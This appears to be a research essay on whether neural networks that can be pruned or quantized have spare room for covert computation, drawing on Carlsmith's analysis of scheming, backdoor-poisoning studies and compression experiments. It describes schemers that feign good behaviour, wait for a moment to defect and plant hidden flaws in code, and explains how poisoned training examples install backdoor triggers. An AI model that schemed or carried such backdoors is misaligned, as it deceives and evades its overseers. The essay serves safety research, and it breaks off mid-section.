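# Does a compressible neural network have spare capacity for hidden computation?

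## The argument from compressibility to free room for hidden computation

Engineers can often make a trained neural network much smaller, usually to save memory and computing time, and it still performs almost as well on the tests they run. This matters for AI safety because if so much of a network can be removed without visible harm, it may have room for covert computation, meaning processing that serves something other than the training task and does not show in the network's ordinary outputs. Whether that follows depends on what the removed parts were doing and how training treats parts that do nothing.

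### Training and compression

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The network consists of layers of units, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The weights, also called parameters, determine how much each input contributes to the sum. Large language models have billions of weights or more.

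Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss is the average surprise per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is one bit. If the probability was one quarter, the loss is two bits. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight w, it computes the slope g, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight moved, and replaces w with w − ηg, where η is a small step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step unless the slope of the loss counteracts the shrinkage. The rule then replaces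 w with (1 − ηλ)w − ηg, where λ sets the strength of the decay.

Pruning removes chosen weights, units or layers or sets them to zero, commonly the weights with the smallest absolute values. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Layer removal is feasible in transformers, the design behind current language models, because each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. If one layer is removed, the next still receives a vector of the right form, without the removed layer's contribution.

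In *Co(ve)rtex*, Al Mamun, Zaree and colleagues (2023) pruned two image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They removed more than half of LeNet-5's 61,000 weights and up to 95 per cent of ResNet-50's 23.5 million, with almost no change in accuracy. They used iterative magnitude pruning, which *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes as a repeated cycle of training the network, masking the smallest weights and returning the remaining ones to their values from an early point in training. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle applied this kind of rewinding to typical computer vision networks and found that, from early in training, they contain small subnetworks that can train on their own to the accuracy of the full network.

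### Scheming and its costs

Interest in covert computation comes largely from work on scheming, which means behaving well in training as a means to power or to other goals beyond the training episode. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether ordinary training methods would produce schemers. He put the probability at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. His basic reason for concern is that if performing well in training is a way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would give a model reason to perform well, while the goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific.

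Carlsmith counters this with what the literature calls the speed argument, which is that a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip. It must first reason from some distant goal to the conclusion that scoring well now would serve that goal. Carlsmith adds that it must also keep checking whether the moment to defect has come, accurately enough to avoid developers' traps. A schemer that works against its developers while still under their control, for example by planting flaws in the code it writes, needs further effort to do the damage and conceal it. All of this uses processing that could have gone to the task, so it may lower the model's performance.

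Carlsmith thinks a model could plausibly notice with little effort that scheming would benefit it, and his toy calculation puts that step at about a thousandth of the model's computation. Checking for a safe opportunity to scheme looks harder. He compares it to choosing the moment for a coup in a closely monitored state whose police constantly try to trick citizens into attempting one. Training may penalize a model that neglects its work by thinking too much about this.

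An older, related argument concerns size instead of speed. *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (Christiano, 2018) asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own ends. Christiano's intuition was that it could not. If the agent reasons its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could start from that conclusion and leave the reasoning out. He offered no proof, and a later comment under the post describes a counter-argument as reasonably convincing, namely that a minimal circuit may itself do some learning and that what it learns may be deceptive. The intuition still explains why size matters here. If the smallest adequate network has no room for a schemer's extra reasoning, the next question is how much larger than that real networks are, and compression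 results appear to answer it.

How much a small drop in performance matters depends on how closely training responds to small differences. The less closely it responds, the more "slack" it has, in the term used by Carlsmith (2023) in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*. Training with little slack pushes a model relentlessly towards the highest reward, which is the score training assigns to its behaviour. Training with a lot of slack can keep models that earn less reward than they could. Carlsmith compares a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits with one whose staff drink martinis at lunch and only sometimes need to make money. He guesses that pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, leaves less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows. He also says that he cannot make the notion much more precise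 and that it may mislead.

Slack in Carlsmith's sense is a property of the training process. Usable slack is instead the room inside a network, meaning the new computation that gradient descent could add from the current weights while keeping the original loss within a set tolerance. A network with plenty of unused weights might still undergo training that penalises every small loss of reward. An extra computation that reduces reward needs lenient training to last, but one that doesn't reduce reward can last under strict training too. Carlsmith makes a similar point about goals. If the only gold objects in training are coins, a model that seeks gold of any kind scores exactly as well as one that seeks gold coins, however strict the training is. The argument from compressibility is meant to show that covert computation likewise doesn't reduce reward. If it succeeded, stricter training of the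 same kind would give no protection.

### Whether parameters are scarce

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that simplicity and speed can enter a prediction about training. In the "contributors to reward" frame, they matter only insofar as they help a model score higher. In the "extra criteria" frame, gradient descent favours simple or fast solutions beyond any effect on reward. This kind of tendency is called an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning process settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Evan Hubinger, who has also written on deceptive models, suggested to Carlsmith that the frames are two ways of looking at the same question. Carlsmith was not yet convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant.

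The difference matters a good deal for the compressibility argument. Carlsmith illustrates the first frame with an argument for expecting schemers. Because so many goals lead to scheming, a schemer can have a simpler goal than a model that values exactly what training rewards. It can store that goal in fewer parameters and use the freed ones to earn more reward. This helps only if parameters are scarce, so that the network has a use for one more. If the network has spare capacity, as in the compressibility argument, then within the first frame a schemer incurs no penalty for the weights its extra reasoning would occupy, but it also gains no advantage from its simpler goal.

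However, spare parameters do not obviously make up for the extra time that hidden reasoning takes. Reasoning that takes ten operations in sequence delays the answer even if half the weights in each layer are idle, unless the network can do that reasoning alongside the task. Carlsmith notes that his estimate may not apply to models that can reason about scheming in parallel with their other work. The argument therefore depends on the kind of compression, since prunable weights within a layer would suggest room for parallel work, while removable layers would suggest spare sequential steps.

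In the second frame, finding that parameters are plentiful shows much less. Weight decay is an example of an extra criterion, because it shrinks a weight whether or not another computation needs the space. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, though he thinks both could be lost in the noise if training is lenient.

### The four steps

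Set out in full, the argument from compressibility runs as follows.

1. Engineers can shrink the network with little rise in its loss.
2. So the parts they removed were not needed.
3. So gradient descent could have set those parts to anything at no cost in loss.
4. So a computation that does not help with the task could occupy them and survive training.

This four-step argument is a reconstruction. No author discussed here combines the steps into an argument about scheming, and Carlsmith's case does not depend on them. The closest statements come from computer security research on how an attacker might hide something in a network that someone else will use.

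Al Mamun and colleagues come closest to the first three steps. They start from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim behind Frankle's results that a large network contains a small "winning ticket" that can perform as well. They call the weights outside the ticket unused parameters and describe the state of those weights as a "don't care", provided it does not interfere with the ticket's results. They conjecture that every overparameterised network (one with more weights than its task requires) can carry hidden data, and that the amount rises with the size of the prunable part.

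The argument depends heavily on the proviso, which leaves open which values of the spare weights do not interfere. A pruning experiment tests only zero. Al Mamun and colleagues treat the prunable share as an upper limit on what the network can hold. They say an attacker can reach this limit by writing values directly into the spare weights, provided that the recipient can read those values out and then prune the weights away. The stored values then never need to take part in the working network's calculations. The limit therefore applies to storage, whereas a covert computation would have to run while the network does its ordinary work.

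In a second version of the attack, which is closer to what training could do, the attacker can only add examples to the training data, and the recipient can only query the finished network. The attacker then can't use the full capacity, because each added example influences many weights at once, each query returns a combined result rather than a single weight, and the network needs some capacity to learn which stored value belongs to which query. Even so, the researchers stored about 900,000 digits, which they put at roughly 300 kilobytes, in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, while the network kept high accuracy on its main task. When they made the added examples resemble ordinary ones, they stored a little over 25,000 digits. At 32 bits each, 95 per cent of that network's weights would come to some 89 megabytes, about three hundred times the larger amount. The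 comparison is loose, because the 95 per cent figure for pruning comes from a different dataset, but it suggests that the prunable share may greatly overstate the capacity that training on data can use.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states the same idea more briefly for backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a network and later sets off with a trigger. According to the report, when a network has far more capacity than a simple task needs, the excess gives "wiggle room" for embedding a backdoor without much effect on the main task, and the redundant weights make the backdoor harder to detect. This claim about simple tasks in oversized networks does not establish that a large model trained on something as varied as human text has similar excess capacity.

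The first three steps hold exactly in at least one setting. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies classifiers that take a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and answer according to its sign. Suppose that inputs have three coordinates and that the third is zero in every ordinary example. The third weight is then always multiplied by zero, so pruning it or setting it to a hundred leaves the loss unchanged, which makes it a degenerate direction. An attacker can exploit this by adding mislabelled training examples with a non-zero third coordinate. The classifier learns to give the attacker's answer whenever that coordinate is non-zero, and behaves normally otherwise. Manoj and Blum prove a general version for data confined to a few dimensions of a larger space, and show that with enough surplus dimensions even a random direction in the input space will usually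 serve as the trigger.

Manoj and Blum formally measure this excess capacity as memorisation capacity, the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the available classifiers could label in any combination while still agreeing with the true labels on ordinary data with probability one. This measure does not involve compression. It counts what a learner could represent beyond its task, and it depends on both the data and the permitted classifiers. Limiting the learner can also remove this excess capacity. In one of their results, capping the overall size of the weights leaves no classifier that fits a sufficiently contaminated training set without error, as long as the trigger changes each input by no more than the margin that separates the classes.

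The three-coordinate example also shows why the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. On ordinary data, the slope of the loss with respect to the third weight is zero, so changing that weight doesn't affect the loss. For the same reason, gradient descent on ordinary data leaves the weight unchanged. The attacker gets a working backdoor by supplying training examples on which the backdoor lowers the loss, and Al Mamun and colleagues hid data in their networks the same way. A schemer's private reasoning would have no such examples to reinforce it unless it helped with the task in some other way. Security research thus supports the claim that networks can hold more than their task requires, but leaves open whether training would build or keep something that no example rewards.

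The research on winning tickets that Al Mamun and colleagues rely on also gives reason to doubt the second step. According to *It's not a lottery, it's a race* (2026), the small subnetwork matches the full one only if its training starts from its original initial values. The paper also describes the view that training a large network works partly by selecting one of many subnetworks that happened to start with good initial values. If that view is right, training may have needed weights that the finished network can do without.

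The second step would fail if the redundancy helps training or robustness, or if the capacity serves rare or difficult inputs. The third would fail if parts of the network are idle because training can hardly reach them. Even if gradient descent could use the spare capacity without increasing the loss, which would satisfy the first three steps, the fourth would fail if nothing keeps a useless computation in place.

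## What a compression result measures

The first step of the argument from compressibility is that engineers can shrink a network with little rise in its loss. How far they can shrink it depends partly on the network and partly on how they run the test. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give an exact definition. Take a finished network with weights w and loss L(w), and a compression method with an adjustable strength P. Let w_P stand for the weights that the method returns at strength P. The network's post-hoc compressibility is the largest P for which

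L(w_P) ≤ L(w) + ε,

where ε is the loss tolerance, the rise in loss that the experimenter accepts.

This measurement depends on four choices by the experimenter. The first is the compression method, since pruning, quantization and layer removal change the weights in very different ways. The second is ε, and the third is the set of inputs used to compute the loss. A part of the network that matters only for unusual inputs looks removable if the test set lacks them. The fourth is whether to repair the network after compression, by retraining or otherwise adjusting the remaining weights.

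Extensive repair of a compressed network, such as retraining, can change what the result measures. Al Mamun and colleagues removed up to 95 per cent of the weights of a ResNet-50 they had trained on handwritten digits. They used iterative magnitude pruning, which resets the surviving weights to early values and retrains them. The figure therefore reflects how small a network can be and still learn to classify those digits, not how many of the full network's trained weights could be removed while the others stayed unchanged.

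### Counting the bits

Pruning studies usually report how many weights are left. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) sets out the usual definitions. A mask assigns one to each weight that is kept and zero to each weight that is removed. The sparsity is the share of zeros, and the compression rate is one divided by the share of ones. A network that loses 90 per cent of its weights therefore has a compression rate of ten.

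The saving in memory is less than tenfold, because whoever runs the pruned network must know which weights survived. Suppose the original has a billion weights at 16 bits each, or 16 billion bits. The 100 million survivors take up 1.6 billion bits. If any tenth of the weights could be the survivors, the most compact record of their positions needs about

−0.1·log₂(0.1) − 0.9·log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

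per original weight, which adds 0.47 billion bits. The total is about 2.07 billion bits, so the network is 7.7 times smaller. With a plain mask of one bit per original weight, it is only 6.2 times smaller.

The mask takes up a larger share of the compressed file when the remaining weights are stored in fewer bits. If engineers also quantize these weights to 4 bits each, the weights take 0.4 billion bits and the mask takes 0.47 billion. More than half of the file then records where the weights are, and the total reduction is about 18-fold, compared with 40-fold if the mask is left out. Removing whole layers avoids nearly all of this extra storage, because 32 bits are enough to record which layers of a 32-layer network remain.

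Counting the remaining weights can also make a pruned network look larger than it is, because pruning sometimes leaves a weight in place but cuts every path connecting it to the input or to the output. In an example from Vysogorets and Kempe, cutting 11 of 21 connections leaves ten, five of which are dead ends. The network is 2.1 times smaller if the dead ends count and 4.2 times smaller if they don't. Heavy pruning can make this gap very large. When they randomly removed 99 per cent of the weights of LeNet-300-100, a small digit classifier, the nominal compression was 100-fold but the effective compression was about 1,000-fold. SynFlow, a pruning method that removes dead ends as it goes, showed no such gap.

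A dead-end weight is a clear example of a degenerate direction, but while it stays cut off, it can't carry information from the input to the output, so it can't be used for hidden computation.

### From nearly equal weights to bits per weight

Quantization raises the question of how precisely each weight must be stored. Urdshals and colleagues approach this using minimum description length, the principle that a good model of some data lets a sender transmit the data in few bits. The sender first transmits the model, then the data encoded with the model's help. Describing the model more precisely lengthens the first part of the message but shortens the second, because better predictions allow shorter codes.

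How precisely the sender must describe the weights depends on how many other settings do almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings around the trained weights whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. If this volume is large, even a rough description will land inside it. For small ε, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that adds a slowly changing correction. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of complexity for deep networks. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the network is more degenerate.

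For example, suppose a network has two weights and its loss is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². The settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. Now suppose the loss is (w₁ − 1)² and w₂ has no effect. The settings with a loss of at most ε then form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½, and the same change in ε makes the area only 10 times smaller. In general, a network with d weights has λ = d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and a lower λ if some directions are degenerate.

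Urdshals and colleagues prove that λ determines how much length is added by describing the model. A two-part code can transmit n data points in a message that is longer than the ideal by about λ·log n. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can match their true distribution exactly.

They then connect λ to quantization by a less formal route. Rounding restricts the weights to a grid with some spacing h, and each grid point stands for a small cell of volume h^d. If the cell around the trained weights is to fit inside the region of good settings, its volume can't exceed V(ε). Leaving out the constant and the correction, this gives h^d ≤ ε^λ. The number of grid values per weight is proportional to 1/h, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits, so the number of bits needed per weight is

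b* ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

At a tolerance of ε = 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6. A network with no degenerate directions has λ/d = ½ and needs about 3.3 bits per weight. A network with λ/d = ⅛ needs about 0.8 bits per weight.

This derivation is weak because it compares only volumes, and a cell with a small volume can still stick out of a long, narrow region. In the strip example, the formula gives ¼·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, but a grid with the same spacing in both directions needs about twice as many. The grid has to be fine enough for w₁, so it uses just as many bits on w₂, which needs none. An ordinary quantizer may therefore gain little from weights that are entirely free.

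### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints (copies saved during training). They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable. At each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to an evenly spaced grid and looked for the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. A network that needs more intervals is less compressible.

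Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer, so the paper uses an estimate. The procedure takes small, noisy training steps around the trained weights, while a restoring force keeps them from drifting away. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these steps, multiplied by a scaling factor. For the largest model, one estimate took about three and a half hours on a high-end processor.

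Over much of training, the critical number of intervals rose linearly with the estimated λ. The fits had an R² of at least 0.98 but excluded some checkpoints. Networks with a higher λ were harder to compress, so the direction of the relationship agrees with the theory.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities also rise with the number of training steps. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the critical number of intervals against training step, the curves looked much like those against λ. Any other quantity that grew steadily during training might have fitted about as well. The shape of the relationship is also unclear. In the formula, λ is proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, but the paper describes the observed relationship as linear in bits in one place and linear in intervals in another. These are hard to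 distinguish over a narrow range.

The formula also fails to give realistic amounts. The estimates of λ were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so a λ of 500 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model would mean that 500 bits are enough for the whole network, or less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are unrealistically low for large networks and sensitive to the procedure's settings. The volume law also describes very small tolerances, and 0.5 is too large to qualify. The experiments support using λ to judge whether a network is becoming more or less compressible as it trains, but not to calculate how many bits it has to spare.

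The tolerance of 0.5 is also large in practical terms. Urdshals and colleagues do not name its unit, but they write the loss with a plain logarithm, as is usual in training, and use log₂ where they count bits, so the unit is almost certainly nats. Perplexity, a common way to express a language model's loss, is e raised to the loss in nats. It equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. A rise of 0.5 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.5, or about 1.65. (If the unit were bits, the factor would be 1.41.) On average, the compressed model gives the correct next token about 61 per cent of the probability that the original gave it.

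*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexities on the same text of 15.0 for Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, and 26.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, which is about an eighth of the size. That is a difference in loss of 0.57 nats. A tolerance of 0.5 therefore accepts a compressed model even if its loss has risen by nearly as much as the gap between these two. Urdshals and colleagues chose 0.5 because the loss begins to climb steeply at about that point, and they found similar trends at other tolerances. The choice matters little for studying trends, but it would greatly overstate how much of a network could be overwritten in training without being noticed.

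The compression method also affected how closely the results followed λ. The linear fits were worse with a cruder quantization method, in which the largest weight set the range of the grid. Urdshals and colleagues also tried factorization, which replaces a matrix of weights with a product of smaller matrices. Networks with a higher λ mostly tolerated less factorization, but the trend flattened late in the training of the largest model.

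### Why the grokking study found no link

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) also compared compressibility with λ and found no relationship. Grokking is a pattern of training in which a network first memorises its examples and much later, suddenly, begins to do well on new ones. The researchers trained small networks on two tasks: adding numbers modulo 113, and telling ordered from disordered states in a simple physical model of a magnet. They could make the same network design either grok or learn steadily by scaling its initial weights up or down.

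They then pruned the smallest weights in each layer, without repair, and recorded accuracy at every level of pruning. Their measure of compressibility is c = 1/(1 − a), where a is the area under the accuracy curve. If a network kept perfect accuracy until it had lost 80 per cent of its weights and then failed completely, a would be 0.8 and c would be 5.

On the addition task, every run reached full accuracy, and both kinds of training produced networks that relied on the same mathematical features. Yet networks that learned steadily from small initial weights were much easier to prune. Within this group, the more compressible networks had a higher final training loss. Under stronger weight decay, Manning-Coe and colleagues could remove 95 per cent of the weights with a 5 per cent drop in accuracy. This advantage disappeared when they raised the batch size, the number of examples in each training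 step, from 64 to 200. Training details that make no difference to a network's accuracy on the task can therefore affect how much of the network looks surplus.

One likely reason for the conflict over λ is that pruning and rounding move the weights by different distances. λ describes the region close to the trained weights. Rounding usually stays in that region, because it moves most weights by at most half a grid step. Pruning moves a weight to zero, however far away that is. The table gives four possible losses for a network with two weights, both equal to 1 after training.

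| Case | Loss | λ | Changes that leave the loss at zero | Loss after pruning w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights matter | (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² | 1 | None | 1 |
| One weight is idle | (w₁ − 1)² | ½ | Any change to w₂ | 0 |
| Both weights tolerate coarse rounding | (w₁ − 1)⁴ + (w₂ − 1)⁴ | ½ | None | 1 |
| Only the product matters | (w₁w₂ − 1)² | ½ | Multiplying one weight by a factor and dividing the other by it | 1 |

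Three of these cases have the same λ, but pruning w₂ leaves the loss unchanged only where that weight is idle. Where both weights tolerate coarse rounding, the loss is very flat near the minimum but still rises if either weight moves far. Where only the product of the weights matters, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, but removing either makes the product zero. A set of networks with different mixtures of these cases could easily show no relationship between λ and how well they prune. The argument for hidden computation also needs evidence that particular weights are idle, which a low λ would not provide.

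The studies also differ in what they compared. Urdshals and colleagues followed one model at a time through training and kept their estimator's settings fixed, because they did not trust comparisons across settings. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared the end points of separate training runs, in networks with at most about 174,000 weights, and scored them by accuracy instead of loss. Their score also averages over every level of pruning, including levels at which the network no longer works. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Testing pruning directly on Pythia might have helped, but when Urdshals and colleagues removed attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) and briefly retrained the models, the results were too irregular to compare with λ. The evidence for a link between λ and compressibility therefore comes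 mainly from quantization within single training runs.

### Repair changes which layers look removable

Most methods for choosing which layers to remove rely on a quick score for each layer. Su and colleagues instead divided four language models into pairs of adjacent layers and tested the removal of every combination of up to six pairs, or up to four in the largest model. They also ran a finer search of one model, layer by layer, bringing the total to about 53,000 pruned models. They evaluated each one before and after a simple repair.

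The repair is a single matrix applied to part of the output of the last layer before the gap. The matrix comes from a least-squares fit on 128 passages of text, which brings the result as close as possible to what the missing layers would have passed on. In three of the four models, the matrix merges into existing weights, so the repaired model is no larger than the pruned one.

Without repair, removing two nearby groups together usually raised the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. This effect faded over about three to six layers. Spreading the removals out therefore worked better, and when four or more groups were removed, the best set was always two or three separate runs of layers. Removing the best single block of adjacent layers instead gave a perplexity 18 to 588 per cent higher. With repair, one linear map could make up for much of the combined loss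 within a block, and for the largest removals the best choice became a single block or a block plus one other run.

The table gives the perplexities that Su and colleagues measured after removing eight layers from each model.

| Model | Layers in full model | Full model | Best set without repair | The same set, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 26.5 | 73.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
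| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.7 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

Whether a network counts as compressible can depend on the choice of repair. At a tolerance of 0.5 nats, a model passes if its perplexity rises by a factor of no more than 1.65. All four models pass after losing eight layers if they are repaired, but only Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B pass without repair. Llama-3.1-8B's log-perplexity rises by 0.90 nats without repair and 0.48 with it, so the model would fail either way at a tolerance of 0.4 nats. Repair can also make a model worse, as the linear map did for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B when it was applied to the set of removed layers that was best without repair.

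These interactions mean that whether a layer is spare can depend on which other layers are removed. Removing either of two layers alone may do little damage, while removing both does much more. Adding up the individual effects can therefore be a poor way to choose what to remove. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the four groups that did the least damage individually gave a perplexity 581 per cent above the lowest possible from removing four groups. When Su and colleagues replaced each removed group with the average of what it normally adds to the residual stream, the interaction remained. They conclude that it comes from the loss of the layers' computation. A successful linear repair also suggests that the removed layers were computing something, part of which a simpler operation could replace.

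Su and colleagues tested only this kind of repair in their exhaustive search. The best layers to remove also depended on the text or questions they used to evaluate the pruned models.

### What the first step establishes

Compression results strongly support step one as a claim that a smaller version of the network exists. For a given compression method, tolerance for lost performance, test set and repair procedure, engineers can often find a network that takes far fewer bits and does nearly as well. Its size is an upper limit on what the task requires of the original network, because a better method might shrink it further, and it doesn't give a single figure for how much of the original is surplus. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2026) describes the lack of a principled, universal measure of model complexity as an obstacle to applying minimum description length to transformers.

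Showing that a compressible network has spare capacity requires evidence about how it performs at many settings of its weights. Pruning tests only the effect of setting weights to zero, and rounding tests only one setting close to the original. Adding random noise tests more of the nearby settings. When Urdshals and colleagues added noise in proportion to the size of each weight, the models mostly tolerated less of it as λ rose. But this still tests only settings near the trained weights, and a new computation might need some weights to take quite different values.

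Suppose a billion-weight network works as well at 4 bits per weight as at 16. The other 12 billion bits are expendable because changing them barely alters what the units compute. Someone with access to the file could perhaps store data in those bits, but a hidden computation can influence the network's behaviour only if the weights that carry it affect what the units compute on at least some inputs.

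## How much a network can be trained to do

Compression experiments test how much can be removed from a trained network. The third step of the argument depends on what gradient descent could add, because a hidden computation needs particular weight values and training would have to find them. Researchers use "capacity" for several measures of what a network can do or learn, and these measures can differ widely for the same network.

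### Four meanings of capacity

The broadest meaning of capacity is expressiveness, or everything a network could compute at some setting of its weights. A network with d weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16d) possible settings, so it can store at most 16 bits per weight. The real limit is lower because many settings compute the same function, and gradient descent may never reach most settings.

Effective model complexity is the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can make a network fit perfectly, starting from new random weights. It depends on the size of the network, the data and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights during training).

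Target-fitting capacity is how well a network can learn new targets within a fixed training budget, starting from its current weights. It doesn't matter whether the network forgets what it learned before.

Usable slack adds the condition that the network must go on doing its original task. The following is a working definition for this discussion, not a standard one. Suppose a trained network has weights w and loss L(w) on its original task. Choose a training method, a tolerance ε, a budget of T training steps, and a kind of new task that comes in different sizes, such as memorising n random facts. The network's usable slack is the largest n for which T steps of training from w can reach weights w′ at which the network has learned the new task and

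L(w′) ≤ L(w) + ε.

The training may mix in examples of the original task to help the network retain it.

Each of these choices can change the answer. A tolerance of 0.5 nats would allow the new task to displace much of what a language model has learned. With a very long budget, training could rebuild most of the network, so the result would hardly depend on the current weights. A network may also have room for more facts but not for a long chain of reasoning, which needs several layers in sequence. A task that resembles the original one can reuse existing parts and may need little new room.

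For the same training method, tasks and budget, a network's usable slack can't exceed what it could learn if it were allowed to forget what it had already learned. A trained network may be able to learn more or less than a fresh one, because earlier training can make new learning easier or harder.

Under this definition, someone supplies examples of the new task, as the attackers did in the security experiments. Even a large amount of usable slack would therefore not show that ordinary training fills it.

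### What training reaches from a fresh start

A linear regression with as many adjustable coefficients as training examples can normally fit any set of answers exactly. Many researchers assume that neural networks can likewise fit about as many examples as they have weights. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring effective model complexity, the largest number of examples a network can be trained to fit. The researchers trained a network on a small set of examples. If it classified all of them correctly, they gave it new random weights and trained it on a new, larger set. They continued until the network failed, then tried three more random starts to rule out bad luck. Requiring only 98 per cent accuracy made little difference to the results.

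A network can also fail because training stopped too early. To rule this out, the researchers checked that the slope of the loss was close to zero and that the loss had stopped falling. They also checked the curvature of the loss, because at a saddle point the slope is zero but the loss still curves downwards in some direction, so further training could lower it. They accepted a result only if they found no direction with clear downward curvature.

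Networks trained this way usually fitted far fewer examples than they had weights. The main exception was convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. They could fit more examples than they had weights when the labels were correct, because a network that has learned a general rule for recognising a class doesn't need to store each image separately. Random labels make such rules useless, and the networks fitted significantly fewer examples with them. Convolutional networks still fitted more random labels per weight than vision transformers or plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

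The number of examples a network could fit also depended on the training method. With correct labels, SGD fitted more examples than full-batch gradient descent, but this advantage disappeared with random labels. Weight decay reduced the number a convolutional network could fit. The same architecture can therefore have different capacities under different training methods, even though its expressiveness is unchanged.

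A network with more weights than examples it can fit does not necessarily have room for hidden computation. In another experiment, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues restricted training to a randomly chosen subspace with fewer dimensions, so that training could adjust fewer independent numbers. This greatly increased the number of examples fitted per adjustable number, and they concluded that standard networks waste parameters. But if a network's extra weights add little to what training can fit, they may also add little room for a hidden computation.

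In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) looked for the tightest limits they could place on a network during training without raising its error on new images. One limit restricted how much each layer could magnify a difference between two inputs, and the other restricted how far its weights could move from their initial values. Every 15 training steps, the researchers pulled the weights back towards the permitted range. Their "excess capacity" is a different measure from Manoj and Blum's.

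They measured capacity with upper bounds on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs. One bound depends mainly on the limits just described, and the other depends mainly on the number of weights. The table compares the results for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on three sets of images in order of difficulty.

| Images | Test error, free → limited | Training error, free → limited | Bound based on weight sizes | Bound based on number of weights |
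|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24% → 21% | 0% → 6% | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ → 1.8 × 10⁸ | 880 → 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% → 52% | 0% → 36% | 1.7 × 10¹¹ → 2.6 × 10⁸ | 930 → 790 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62% → 62% | 0% → 41% | 4.5 × 10¹³ → 8.9 × 10⁸ | 1,100 → 890 |

The bound based on weight sizes fell by a factor of about 56 on the easiest set and about 50,000 on the hardest, with no rise in test error. The other bound fell by only 11 to 19 per cent, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the choice of bound. The quantity they limit can't exceed 1 here, and both bounds are far too loose to estimate it, so only the changes in them are informative.

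The training error matters more than the test error for the compressibility argument. The networks fitted every training image without limits, but misclassified up to 41 per cent of them once limits were imposed. The capacity that looked unnecessary for classifying new images had been fitting the training images. An engineer who cares only about test error can give up this capacity, but a new computation that displaced it would raise the training loss.

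### How many bits the weights hold

Experiments on storage show more directly how much training can put into a language model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with between one million and half a billion weights from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a name and randomly chosen details such as a birth date, university and employer. Specifying one person's details out of all the possible combinations takes about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The researchers used each model's loss on the names and details, excluding the surrounding wording, to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

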